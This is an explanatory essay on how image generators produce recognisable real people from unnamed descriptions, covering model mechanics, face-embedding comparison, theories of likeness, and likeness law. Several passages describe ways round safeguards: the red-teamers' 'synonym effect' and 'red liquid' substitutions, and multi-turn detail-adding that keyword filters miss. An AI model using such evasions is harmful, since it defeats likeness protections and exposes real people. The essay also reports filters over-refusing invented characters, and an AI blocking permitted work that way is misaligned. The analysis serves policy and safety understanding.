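# How image and video models should handle prompts that describe a real person without a name or photo

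## How a text prompt produces a face

Image and video generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a clip. Sometimes the result contains a likeness, meaning a figure that a viewer can recognise as a particular real person, even though the prompt included neither a name nor a photograph. The user may have wanted the likeness and described the person without naming them, which is called an implicit prompt. Or the user had nobody in mind, and the model produced a face it had learned in training. Companies that run these systems need a policy for both cases, and they usually have to apply it without knowing which case they have.

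In the Google developer forum thread *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a user who makes reference pictures for fictional characters describes giving Google's AI a photograph of a friend taken from behind, with no face visible. The user asked it to turn the friend round and give her a face. The resulting face resembled the actress Jennifer Lawrence, and the system then refused to work on the image "for a while". The user complained that if the filters exist to stop deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people), the generator shouldn't be producing near-deepfakes.

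According to a reply in the thread, the training data may contain many pictures of celebrities, so a generic request for a beautiful woman often produces a famous actor's face by accident, which triggers the anti-deepfake filters. The reply suggests describing the face in more specific detail. It is unclear whether the writer has any connection to Google. The reply cites no sources and doesn't explain the term "RPI block", so its explanation is best treated as an informed guess.

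The evidence for the resemblance is also weak. With other pictures, the user had asked Gemini, Google's chat model, whether the woman looked like someone famous. Lawrence's name came up regularly, even for a face with dark skin, and a new prompt quickly brought up other actresses. A leading question like that can get a chat model to give names whatever the picture shows. The user also didn't learn why the blocks happened. In a related thread, *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, the same user ran an automated analysis of another blocked picture and got four possible causes, only one of them a celebrity filter. Two of the user's other apps accepted that picture. Still, the way these systems work makes the sequence in the Lawrence case (no name, a famous-looking face, a block) quite likely.

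### What the model learns from captions

An image generator learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the pictures it makes for a caption resemble the training pictures with similar captions. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues point out that caption writers mention the main subject but omit details such as the sink in a kitchen or the number, colour and size of objects. Some captions from the web are advertisements with little connection to the picture. The caption of an actor's press photograph would probably give the actor's name but not describe the shape of the jaw.

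To fix this, the OpenAI team trained a second model to write long descriptive captions, then trained the image generator DALL·E 3 on a mixture of 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. Prompt following improved. Betker and colleagues did not study faces, but a plausible side effect is that the model can now also connect a face it once linked mainly with a name to words about hair, clothes and setting.

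After training, the model holds a probability distribution, p(image | prompt), which says how likely each possible picture is given the words. Every added word narrows the range. "A person" leaves almost everything open, while an age, a hairstyle and a decade rule out most of it. But no prompt fixes every feature of a face, and a picture of someone facing the camera has to have one. It helps to split the probability up:

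p(image | prompt) = Σ p(face | prompt) × p(image | face, prompt)

where the sum runs over all possible faces. (No real model contains a list of faces. This is only a way to picture what happens.) If the prompt doesn't settle the face, the term p(face | prompt) does, and that term comes from the training data. Where it spreads thinly over countless faces, each attempt gives a new stranger. Where many of the training pictures that fit the prompt show one much-photographed person, a good deal of the probability can sit on that person. In the forum case the photograph fixed the hair, the build and the clothes, and left the face to this term.

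*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can produce a face. Identity memorization is the model's ability to reproduce a specific real person's face that it learned in training. Identity fabrication is the invention of a plausible face from cues such as the ethnicity or sex that a name suggests. Fabricated faces are not necessarily varied. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people the model generated tended by default to look white, female and young, and that repeated runs of one vague prompt could produce very similar pictures.

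### Two ways of making the picture

Most image generators of the past few years use diffusion. During training, engineers add random noise to pictures, and the network learns to use the caption to predict what noise to remove. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and repeats the removal many times. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes the same process for video. The rough layout tends to settle early and the fine detail late, so a pale oval gradually becomes a face as each step pulls it towards faces the network has learned to associate with the words in the prompt. The starting noise depends on a random number, the seed, so the same prompt gives different pictures when the seed changes. Sora works on many frames at once to keep a subject the same throughout, so a resemblance in one frame will usually last for the whole clip.

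An autoregressive model makes a picture roughly as a language model writes a sentence. It produces small pieces (tokens) in order, and the probability of each depends on the prompt and all the earlier pieces: p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = Π p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, prompt). OpenAI's (2025) addendum to the GPT-4o system card describes the image generator inside ChatGPT as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E. Chance enters at every piece instead of only at the start, and early pieces constrain later ones. If the eyes and forehead already resemble a face the model has learned well, the rest of that face becomes the most likely continuation. The 4o generator also accepts pictures as input, which makes requests like the one on the forum possible. Both methods sample from patterns learned in training rather than looking up a stored photograph, so the difference between them matters less for likeness than it might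 seem.

### One request through a product

In commercial products, a user's words rarely go straight to the image model. If someone types "a portrait of a veterinarian" into a chat product, the chat model reads the request first and can decline it. If it accepts, it normally rewrites the request, partly because an image model trained on long captions does better with long prompts. Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short requests, and one of the examples they gave it turned "a man holding a sword" into a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest. So the rewriting model may add the details that narrow down the face, and the user may never see them.

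Rewriting prompts also serves as a safeguard. OpenAI had ChatGPT remove the names of public figures before the text reached DALL·E 3. In one published example, ChatGPT replaced Nelson Mandela's name with a description of a well-respected elderly Black politician and left the rest of the scene unchanged. Removing the name made the prompt implicit, and OpenAI included the picture among its examples of public figures appearing without an explicit request.

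The prompt check comes next and judges the request before any image exists. In 2023 this check used classifiers and lists of forbidden words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that tests the request against policy, followed by a "safety reasoning model" that examines all text and pictures going into the generator. After generation, the same safety model examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

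A missing name affects every step that works on text. Blocklists and rules that remove names have nothing to act on. A language model can still infer whom a description fits, but it can also fail to. During generation, the image model is less likely to produce one particular face it has learned, though it still can. The missing name makes little difference only at the output check, which examines the face itself. In 2023, OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally drew public figures whom nobody had named, and partly for that reason it added a classifier for finished images.

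Google Cloud makes the same division in its error codes, with one "Celebrity" code for the prompt (29310472) and another for the output image (15236754). In the forum thread *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer reported getting the prompt code after requesting a close-up of a "John Smith" with short brown hair and a suit. If Google's description of the code is accurate, a very common name was enough to trigger the celebrity check on the prompt, but a description of a real celebrity without a name might pass it.

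The second code, 15236754, probably bears on the Lawrence case. Google Cloud's page on its video model Veo shows this code in a sample error about an *input* image. When a user asks for a further edit to a face that the generator has just made, the face becomes an input and is subject to a check on uploaded pictures. Xerost, in *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, reports a refusal of this kind for a reference photo of an artist, before generation had begun. Such a check would explain how a system can produce a picture and then refuse to edit it, although nobody has confirmed that this happened in the Lawrence case. Settings also vary. Google's *Enum ProminentPeople.Known*, a page of programming documentation, shows that one Google interface allows prominent people by default and lets the developer block them.

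OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives results for 685 policy-violating images that testers had deliberately provoked. The prompt check caught 529 of them, and the output check, which examines the finished image, caught another 129, nearly one in five of the total. Together the two checks caught 658, or 96.1%. These figures cover all types of policy violation, including violence and sexual content, and likeness is not reported separately. The share that only the output check can catch is probably larger for implicit prompts.

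### Comparing two faces with numbers

Output checks for likeness and most experiments on learned faces need a way to decide whether two pictures show the same person. The standard tool is a face embedding, a list of numbers that a recognition network computes from a picture of a face. Two pictures of one person give similar lists. ArcFace, which many of these studies use, returns 512 numbers. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026), a study of how to make a generator forget a face, scales each list, as a vector, to length 1. The cosine similarity of two faces is then their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones.

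With three numbers in place of 512, suppose the gallery, the stored set of known faces, holds two people:

- person A: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- person B: (0.96, 0, 0.28)

A generated face has the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to A is 0.6×0 + 0.8×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.48. Its similarity to B is 0.96×0 + 0×0.6 + 0.28×0.8 ≈ 0.22.

Whether 0.48 counts as a match depends on the chosen threshold. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system that uses ArcFace, reports a match above 0.35, so it would identify the generated face as person A. *LAFR* (2025), which restores damaged photographs of faces, requires 0.6, so it would not. *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) accepts two reference faces as distinct people only if they score below 0.3. By that test, B would count as a different person from the generated face, but A would not. These systems have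 different purposes and use different versions of the network, so their thresholds don't transfer. A lower threshold produces more false matches between different people, and a higher one misses more real likenesses. Picture quality also matters. In *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test set, scores for same-person and different-person pairs separated almost perfectly for clear frontal faces but overlapped heavily for blurred, hidden or sideways ones.

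If the gallery contains more than one person, the check must also choose which one to report. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* averages each person's embeddings and picks the person whose average is closest to the face, so a face can pass the threshold for person A and still be matched to someone else. The check cannot match a face to anyone outside the gallery.

The same calculation works without a gallery. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) generates faces from ten fixed seeds and compares them with one another. A high average similarity means that the model keeps producing the same face, regardless of whose it is.

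### Four situations

A recognisable face can come out of a prompt without a name in four ways:

1. The user means a real person and describes them. This is the implicit prompt in its plain form.
2. The user wants a lookalike, someone who resembles a particular real person without being that person. This is a lookalike request.
3. The user means nobody, and a face the model has learned appears anyway, through identity memorization.
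4. The model invents a face, and it happens to match someone. This is a chance resemblance, with no learning of that person's face behind it.

The score of 0.48 against person A is compatible with any of the four situations. The first two differ in the user's intention and the last two in the model's training, and the picture shows neither. If the forum user's face did resemble Jennifer Lawrence, the third situation is more likely, because there are so many photographs of her. Another forum user, VASANTH_JANY, complained that Google's video tool had begun to reject an invented character as a "prominent" person. That could be the third situation, the fourth, or a false match. The complaint is weak evidence, because it still has an unfilled "choose one" placeholder where it should give the origin of the images. If the policy allows the character, the block is an over-refusal.

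Running the same prompt again with new seeds can help distinguish the third situation from the fourth. A chance resemblance should mostly disappear, whereas a learned face should keep appearing. The test isn't conclusive, because a model can also repeatedly produce a default face that belongs to no one. Alper and colleagues found that unfamiliar names with similar demographic associations led to nearly the same average face.

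## When a generated face counts as a real person's likeness

A similarity score measures how alike two faces are. It leaves open whether a picture shows a given person, and whether anybody would take it for that person. People use the word "likeness" for all of these, usually without trouble, because an ordinary photograph of someone also looks like them and their friends also recognise it. With generated faces these can come apart, so it helps to have separate definitions:

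- A picture *resembles* a person if the face in it shares enough visible features with theirs.
- A picture is *of* a person if something about how it came into being, such as who sat for it, ties it to that person. Philosophers call this depiction.
- A picture is *recognisable as* a person if viewers who know that person's face identify them in it.

### Why resemblance does not settle whom a picture shows

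The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known case against explaining pictures by resemblance in *Languages of Art* (1968). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, resemblance is reflexive (everything resembles itself) and symmetric (if A resembles B, then B resembles A), but representation is neither. For example, a portrait of the Duke of Wellington represents the Duke, but the Duke doesn't represent the portrait, even though he resembles it as much as it resembles him.

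Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare face embeddings, has both properties Goodman listed. The similarity of a face to itself is 1, and sim(a, b) = sim(b, a). So even a perfect face comparison would only measure resemblance, and showing that an image is a picture of A would require some further fact.

Goodman's argument leaves room for resemblance to play a part. In *Depiction*, Hyman (2015) defends a qualified resemblance theory and argues that philosophers have confused a picture's sense with its reference. Roughly, the sense is the kind of thing the picture shows (a woman of about sixty in a raincoat), and the reference is the particular woman it shows, if any. Resemblance may well explain the sense. Many generated faces have a sense but no reference, because they show no particular person.

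The British philosopher Richard Wollheim held that viewers see a subject *in* a picture, and that a standard determines whether they see the right one. In his example, a film fan looks at Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII and sees Charles Laughton, who played the king in a 1933 film. The fan is wrong because Holbein meant to paint the king. For a photograph, the standard depends largely on who was in front of the camera.

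A photograph can resemble someone without being a photograph of them. Suppose someone photographs Anna, who has an identical twin, Beth. The photograph resembles both of them about equally, but it is a photograph of Anna, and nobody could tell that from the print alone. Beth's colleagues, who have never met Anna, would say it was Beth.

Now suppose an image generator produces the same face without a sitter. Whose likeness it is could depend on the user's intention, which is a little like a painter's, or on the photographs the model was trained on, which are a little like what a camera records. These can point to different people, as when a user describes Beth to a model trained on pictures of Anna but none of Beth. There is no agreed answer to whom that picture depicts, and the company running the generator could rarely find out whom the user meant or which photographs produced the face.

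Recognisability is easier to test, because one can show the picture to people. Anna's and Beth's friends will each recognise the sister they know, so the picture is a likeness of both, for different audiences. This fits the consequences, because both sisters will hear about the picture if it is humiliating. The drawback is that Anna can't consent to the use of her own face without also releasing a face that passes for Beth's.

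### Who has to recognise the face

Resemblance and depiction each relate a picture to a person. Recognisability also needs an audience. One way to write it down is as a share:

r(x, p, A) = (people in A who know p's face and identify p in picture x) / (people in A who know p's face)

If a hospital nurse has 30 colleagues and 24 of them recognise the nurse in a generated picture, r is 0.8. Dividing by the population of the country instead would make r practically zero, and no private person could ever have a likeness. The viewers must also identify the person without a leading question like the one in the Jennifer Lawrence case. They don't have to know the person's name, so "that's the man from the bakery" counts as an identification.

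A picture of a film character may also be a likeness of the actor who plays the role. Most viewers will name the character, so testing for the actor's likeness requires viewers who know the actor's face from elsewhere, and cropping out the costume helps. These viewers will mostly fail to recognize the actor if a mask or heavy make-up defines the role, but they will succeed if the actor's own features are visible. Permission to use the character may then not be enough. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), a US federal appeals court allowed two actors from the comedy *Cheers* to pursue a claim over animatronic figures in airport bars, although the studio had licensed its characters to the bars' operator. The judges reasoned that actors who play a part keep the rights to their own likeness.

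A caricature of a politician exaggerates whatever sets the face apart, so it is an inaccurate record of the face, but people who follow the news recognize the politician at once. The drawing may score low when compared with a face embedding computed from photographs, but it is still a likeness by the definition above, with newspaper readers as the audience. Whether a company should allow caricature is a separate question, and most of the laws discussed below leave room for it.

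A photograph of a paid impersonator shows the impersonator, whose family would recognise them, even though strangers recognise the star. Whether it is also the star's likeness should be judged by people who know the star's face, and their answer depends on how good the impersonation is. A generated lookalike involves no impersonator, so if the face is recognisable only as the star's, the star is the only real person the picture can affect.

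Death changes who can consent and, over time, who can recognise the face. Family and friends can recognise someone who died last year, but viewers can recognise someone who died in 1700 only from portraits. Companies have sometimes used death as the cutoff. Rosenberg recounts in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that OpenAI's video app Sora allowed depictions of celebrities as long as they were dead, and users filled it with disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI then let estates ask for a person's removal. Those videos were likenesses under all three definitions, and the dispute was over whose permission OpenAI needed and whether estates should have to find the videos and complain.

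The hardest case for a company is a private person known only to friends. The relevant audience may be a few dozen people whom the company can't ask, and the person isn't in any gallery of known faces. Recognition by a small audience can still be enough in law. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), an advertiser had used a photograph of a mother and child bathing, taken from behind, with no names or visible faces. The woman's husband recognised them, and New York's highest court held that a jury could find them identifiable. Because it was a real photograph, nobody doubted whom it showed, and the only issue was whether anyone could tell. With a generated picture, the friends' recognition also has to help establish whom it shows.

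### Four American cases without a name or a photograph

Long before image generators existed, advertisers who couldn't get a celebrity hired someone similar. The resulting lawsuits are the closest precedent for implicit prompts because the advertisers used neither the celebrity's name nor their photograph.

In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), the fashion house had put a secretary, Barbara Reynolds, in an advertisement because she looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. New York law forbids using a living person's "portrait or picture" in advertising without written consent. The picture was of Reynolds, who had consented, but the judge read "portrait or picture" to include a close and purposeful resemblance and granted Onassis an injunction. The judge still allowed Reynolds to use the resemblance at parties and in dramatic works, but not in advertisements.

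*Allen v. National Video* (1985) concerned a lookalike of the director Woody Allen in an advertisement for a video rental chain. Under the New York statute, the federal judge Constance Baker Motley reasoned, the picture would count as Allen's portrait only if most people who could identify a real photograph of Allen would take it for him. Merely reminding people of him wasn't enough. Motley declined to decide that question without a trial. She instead ruled for Allen under the federal law against misleading advertising, because consumers were likely to think he had endorsed the chain.

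Motley's test is very nearly the ratio r given above, with the threshold at one half. It rightly relies on people who know the face, and on whether they think the image shows that person. It is also demanding, since many generated faces that make viewers think of an actor would fail it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went much further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had run an advertisement showing a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery beside the set of the quiz show *Wheel of Fortune*, whose hostess was Vanna White. The court held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the California statute, but that she could still sue under California's judge-made right of publicity, which protects a person's identity however an advertiser evokes it. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, so a claim under this right does not require a face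 that resembles the person's or is recognised as theirs.

When the court refused to rehear *White*, Judge Alex Kozinski objected in dissent that famous people would now control anything that reminded viewers of them. His objection has force for image generators, because under a rule like the one in *White*, a company would have to watch for every prop and setting associated with a celebrity, even when the face belonged to nobody. The ruling is better understood as a limit on advertising than as an account of likeness, since the judges refused to call the robot a likeness.

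The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to voice in *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a commercial. When she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her as closely as possible. The California statute didn't help Midler, because the voice on the recording belonged to someone else. The court held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was still a wrong under California law.

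In all four cases the advertiser deliberately chose the imitation, so the opinions give little guidance on a generator that defaults to a face it learned in training when the user had nobody in mind. They also concern celebrities and commercial use. In other situations, Americans have relied on what the law blog Byte Back (2026) calls a patchwork of state laws. Eight states have passed statutes on AI-generated replicas of a voice or likeness, and some mainly cover performers and celebrities.

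### The newer laws and bills

Legislators have since written rules with generated pictures in mind. The five below describe the link between picture and person in different words, but none requires the maker to have started from a photograph or typed a name, so an image made from a description can fall under any of them. They differ more on what the maker has to know or intend, and on whether they cover making the picture or only publishing it.

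**European Union.** Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and "would falsely appear to ...". Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses an AI system professionally to disclose that such content is artificial. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm William Fry in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

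The European Commission (2026) explained the definition in guidelines two weeks earlier. It says the resemblance must be "appreciable", which it takes to mean a high level of similarity, judged by an objective comparison of distinctive features. Lookalikes are included, since one of its examples of a deepfake is a video of "an individual resembling a politician" giving a speech. A deepfake does not require an intention to deceive. The relevant audience is the one the publisher can reasonably foresee, and if it includes children or elderly people, it may be enough that the content would fool them.

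The Commission reads the word "existing" surprisingly broadly, to cover people who "can plausibly exist". A realistic face that belongs to nobody can therefore be a deepfake too, and only things like dragons and flying humans clearly fall outside the definition. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *Always read the label* that the industry had hoped for a narrower reading. The Commission's reason is that an invented person can mislead viewers just as well as a real one can. That is true, but this reading makes the word "existing" almost redundant. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could decide otherwise.

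The labelling duty therefore helps little in deciding whose face a picture shows, because it can apply equally to an implicit prompt, a chance resemblance and a complete invention. A label also doesn't make a picture lawful. The Commission adds that national laws on personality rights still apply to deepfakes of real people, as does data protection law if the person is alive and identifiable. The duty is lighter for satire and evident fiction, which need only a label that doesn't spoil the work.

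**The US TAKE IT DOWN Act**, a federal law in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It also covers computer-made images, which it calls "digital forgeries", if a reasonable person would find them "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". A person is identifiable if the image shows their "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a birthmark. For adults, the prosecution must show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

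The Act protects a private person as much as a celebrity. But it also requires that the person "appears" in the picture, which sounds more like a test of depiction than of recognition. It is arguable whether a stranger appears in a generated picture that matches them by chance. In practice the 48-hour duty probably matters more here, because the person only has to find and report the picture.

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. A replica is a new, highly realistic, computer-generated imitation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". This is a recognisability test, but the bill doesn't specify who must be able to recognise the person. "Individual" includes the dead, and the right would last for ten years after death. It could then be renewed for five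 years at a time while the likeness remains in authorised public use, up to a maximum of 70 years after death.

Liability would begin when someone makes the replica available to the public, so a user who generates a picture and doesn't share it wouldn't be liable. An ordinary publisher would be liable only if they knew it was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. A user who posted a face without realising whose it was would become liable only if somebody told them and they didn't remove it promptly. News, biography, satire and parody would be exempt unless the replica is sexually explicit.

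The bill targets products that are primarily designed or marketed to make unauthorised replicas of "specifically identified" people, or that have little other commercial use. So a provider of a general-purpose image model wouldn't be liable for a user's replica merely because it supplied the tool.

The bill is not law. The office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, announced on 18 June 2026 that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Blackburn's attempt to pass it in the full Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

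Article 1018 of **China's Civil Code**, in force since 2021, protects a person's likeness, which the official English translation defines as an external image in recordings, sculptures, drawings or other media "by which the person can be identified". This definition is the clearest use of recognisability among the five, and it doesn't depend on realism, since it includes drawings. Article 1019 forbids forging someone's likeness with information technology. It also forbids making, using or publishing a likeness without consent unless another law allows it.

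Because the Chinese Code includes the word "making", generating a picture can itself be an infringement, whereas the American and Danish texts concern pictures that someone publishes. A 1986 Chinese law required the maker to be seeking profit, but the Code does not. Damages normally depend on fault, so a user who got a stranger's face by accident would have a defence against paying them, though probably not against having to delete the picture. Close relatives can bring the claim after the person depicted dies.

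The Danish government wants to put a similar right into copyright law. Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self* describes the earlier draft, in which a new section 73a bars anyone from publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as appearance or voice, without consent. Protection continues for 50 years after death. The Danish Ministry of Culture (2025) specified that the section covers all natural persons, including foreigners, so a person does not have to be famous to be protected. The draft does not mention intent to deceive. Still, "imitation" suggests copying, and a Danish court might well find that a chance resemblance is not an imitation.

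The Danish law's start date has slipped repeatedly. The ministry's draft set it for 31 March 2026 and a later version for 1 July, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026). The government introduced a new bill on 8 October. The bill would still allow satire, parody and social criticism unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation, as Euronews reports in *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, whose photograph was turned into a video without her consent, told the newspaper B.T. (2026) that she hoped the law would take effect at the turn of the year.

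Cyprus was the first to create a right against deepfake imitations of a person's physical characteristics. Its parliament added the right to copyright law in March 2026 and took the term "deepfake" from Article 3(60) of the AI Act, as Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* (2026) explains. The Commission's broad reading of "existing" in that article may cause less trouble in Cyprus, since an invented person has no physical characteristics of their own to imitate and can't sue.

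### The definition used from here on

Apart from the EU's labelling duty and the ruling in *White*, these rules mostly depend on whether someone can identify the person. They are vague about who that someone is. A company that wants to apply or test a rule has to be more definite, so the working definition is this:

*A generated image is a likeness of a person, for a stated audience, if people in that audience who know what the person looks like would recognise them in it without prompting.*

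The audience might be the general public, the viewers of a particular series, or the friends and colleagues of a private person. Anyone who reports a result should name the audience, because a picture can be a likeness to one group but not to another, and should state what share of viewers must agree that it shows the person. Motley's "most people" is a reasonable default for a dispute over an advertisement, but a company might choose a lower share for sexual images, because a few acquaintances who recognize the person can do a lot of damage.

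Setting and clothes can help viewers recognise someone, as Allen's own films on the counter did in the video-rental advertisement, but the figure itself has to contribute. A simple check is to replace the figure with an unrelated person of the same age and build. If viewers still give the same name, they are identifying the person from the setting, as they largely did with Samsung's robot, and the face isn't a likeness.

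The definition of a likeness does not depend on the user's intention, because viewers can recognise a colleague in a picture even if nobody meant them to. Intention may still affect what a system should do about a likeness, and several of the laws above make it relevant to liability.

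## How a prompt can point to someone without a name

An image model may draw a recognisable person whether the prompt's description fits only one person or millions. Users can point to someone without a name in five main ways: a role or deed that belongs to nobody else, objects and titles that people associate with that person, a vague type with few famous members, a physical description, and details added over several turns. Some of these are much easier to detect than others, and they don't all work on the same people.

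### The arithmetic of singling someone out

In information theory, bits measure how much a clue narrows down the candidates. A clue that rules out half of them gives one bit, and one that rules out three quarters gives two. In general, a clue that fits a share s of the candidates gives log₂(1/s) bits. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and log₂(8,200,000,000) is 32.9, so singling out one of them takes 33 bits.

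Suppose a user describes a woman in her thirties with brown hair and green eyes. The shares below are rough and only for illustration:

| Clue | Share of people who fit | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 1/2 | 1.0 | 4.1 billion |
| in her thirties | 1/7 | 2.8 | 586 million |
| brown hair | 1/2 | 1.0 | 293 million |
| green eyes | 1/50 | 5.6 | 5.9 million |

Together, the four clues provide a little over 10 bits of information and leave about six million women. This estimate multiplies the shares as if the clues were independent, but hair and eye colour aren't quite, so the true number would be somewhat different. More adjectives of the usual kind don't narrow this down much, because a strong jaw or a warm smile fits many people.

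A rare office narrows the possibilities far more. The world has roughly 200 heads of government, so "head of government" provides about 25 bits, and the name of the country provides the other 7.6. The value of a clue also depends on the clues before it. "Woman" provides one bit in the general population, but it would provide 3.3 bits among heads of government if only 20 of the 200 were women.

Less information is enough to single out a person in an image generator, because it can reproduce from memory only the faces it has learned. If it had learned 10,000 people, 13.3 bits would be enough to pick out one. If the green-eyed woman's traits were as common among them as in the earlier calculation, her description would fit about seven of them. If one woman appears in most of the training photographs of the seven, the description can produce her likeness, even though it fits six million people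 and the user had nobody in mind.

### Deeds, objects and types

"The sixteenth president of the United States" describes only Abraham Lincoln. A keyword filter, which compares a prompt with a stored list of words and phrases, has trouble catching descriptions like this. A company can add the phrase to the list, but users can describe any office or action in dozens of ways, and the list goes out of date whenever someone new takes office. Catching these prompts requires a system, such as a language model, that can use facts about people to identify who is being described.

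The second route uses things that people associate with someone, like Charlie Chaplin's bowler hat and small moustache. It also includes titles and nicknames, which are the easiest for a keyword filter to catch. An album title, for example, is usually distinctive and a company can list it, although this will also block someone who wants a picture of the album on a shelf. Objects are much harder to filter because a phrase like "bowler hat" is ordinary, and blocking it would stop a lot of harmless pictures.

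In 2023, outside experts testing DALL·E 3's safeguards for OpenAI before its release found that keywords suggestive of a public figure could produce a picture of that person without the name. OpenAI called this the "synonym effect". The same testers used a similar trick to get violent pictures, writing "red liquid" instead of "blood". In both cases the words are harmless, but their combination or the resulting picture breaks the rule.

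An associated object can also lead to a real person by accident. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes prompts that read like online shop titles for ordinary items, such as printed T-shirts. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model from 2022, responded to these prompts with pictures of real people wearing the products, and the researchers could trace one of them to a named person. This is closer to copying a training photograph than to learning a face, and the model is old. But a user who typed such a prompt could reasonably assume that the person in the picture was invented.

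A vague description can point to a real person if only a few of the people it fits are very famous. OpenAI reported that the early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a real public figure when the prompt contained only an abstract description like "a famous pop-star". The phrase does little to identify anyone, since thousands of people fit it, but the photographs are concentrated on a small number of stars. This is probably the hardest case for a keyword filter, because none of the words are objectionable and the user may well have wanted an invented star. OpenAI's own removal of names could create such prompts, because ChatGPT often replaced a name with only an occupation.

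### Describing only the face

A keyword filter has nothing to match in a purely physical description, unless the description includes a rare mark. A tattoo or scar that one person in a million has provides about 20 bits of identifying information, but only people who know about the mark could use it to identify its owner.

Psychologists have measured how well people can identify a face from words. The most thorough recent work is *Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022). In one of its studies, 36 people each wrote descriptions of ten young white men from photographs. Another 410 people read the descriptions and tried to pick each man out of four similar-looking faces. The photograph they saw of him was different from the one the writer had used. They chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

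That is respectable, but picking one face out of four takes only 2 bits, and a describer in the table above is more than 22 bits short. The other three faces matched the man's sex, age and build, so readers didn't have to work those out, yet the readers still failed more than a third of the time. Readers did worse in two earlier experiments that Tyler and colleagues cite, choosing correctly 27% of the time from five faces and 23% from ten.

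Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the description. When Tyler and colleagues gave new readers only the three best descriptions of each face, accuracy rose to 91%, compared with 43% for the three worst. It isn't known why some descriptions worked better. The researchers found no link between accuracy and which features the writers mentioned, and people with exceptional face recognition wrote only slightly better descriptions than others (65% against 60%).

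In another of their studies, 51 pairs of students sat on opposite sides of a screen. Each student had one photograph, and the two had to decide by talking whether their photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 81% when a student worked alone with both photographs side by side. The drop came entirely from photographs of different people, which the students wrongly said were the same person 42% of the time, compared with 23% when they could see both. When one student mentioned a feature, the other perhaps agreed too readily that their own photograph had it.

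A human or automated reviewer who checks whether a physical description could fit a particular person will therefore often say yes when the prompt describes someone else. Physical descriptions also fit many people, so blocking prompts because of a possible match would produce many over-refusals and catch few real attempts.

These results come from people, not image models, and the photographs were plain studio portraits of strangers. A user who describes a celebrity has seen the face many times and may do better. Researchers who build face generators for police work still doubt that text is enough. *IdentiFace* (2026), a system for producing suspects' faces, adds simple sketches and very low-resolution pictures to the witness's description because text alone fits too many faces, and it lets the operator correct the result over several rounds.

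### Adding details over several turns

Police artists revise a sketch in rounds as the victim responds to it, and some now do this with image generators. Clark's *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches* describes a forensic artist in Goodyear, Arizona, who draws a sketch from the victim's description and then uses AI to turn it into a lifelike picture. The artist asks the system to make the man older or younger, or his chin a little wider, until the victim says "that's the guy".

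Each of those requests would pass any filter. A keyword filter applied to the latest message would find only "make the chin wider", and even the whole conversation might contain no clue to who the man is. The user mentally compares each image with the real man, so the generator only has to follow instructions and doesn't need to have learned his face. That makes this the route that could work on a private person, since the roles, titles and types described earlier mostly lead to famous people.

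A user can also describe someone without words, by repeatedly choosing the pictures that look most like them. EvoFIT, a program that British researchers developed for police witnesses, works this way. It shows the witness a set of faces, asks which ones look most like the suspect overall, and combines the chosen faces into new ones. In *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?*, witnesses went through this selection twice before they adjusted details such as skin tone and added hair. Choosing one picture out of four supplies at most 2 bits, so a user would need at least eleven choices to make up the 22 bits missing from the earlier example. In practice, the number rises because the pictures won't divide the candidates evenly, but falls because the user needs only a likeness, not a perfect match. *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging* likewise describes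 the aim of police composites as a face good enough for somebody to recognise.

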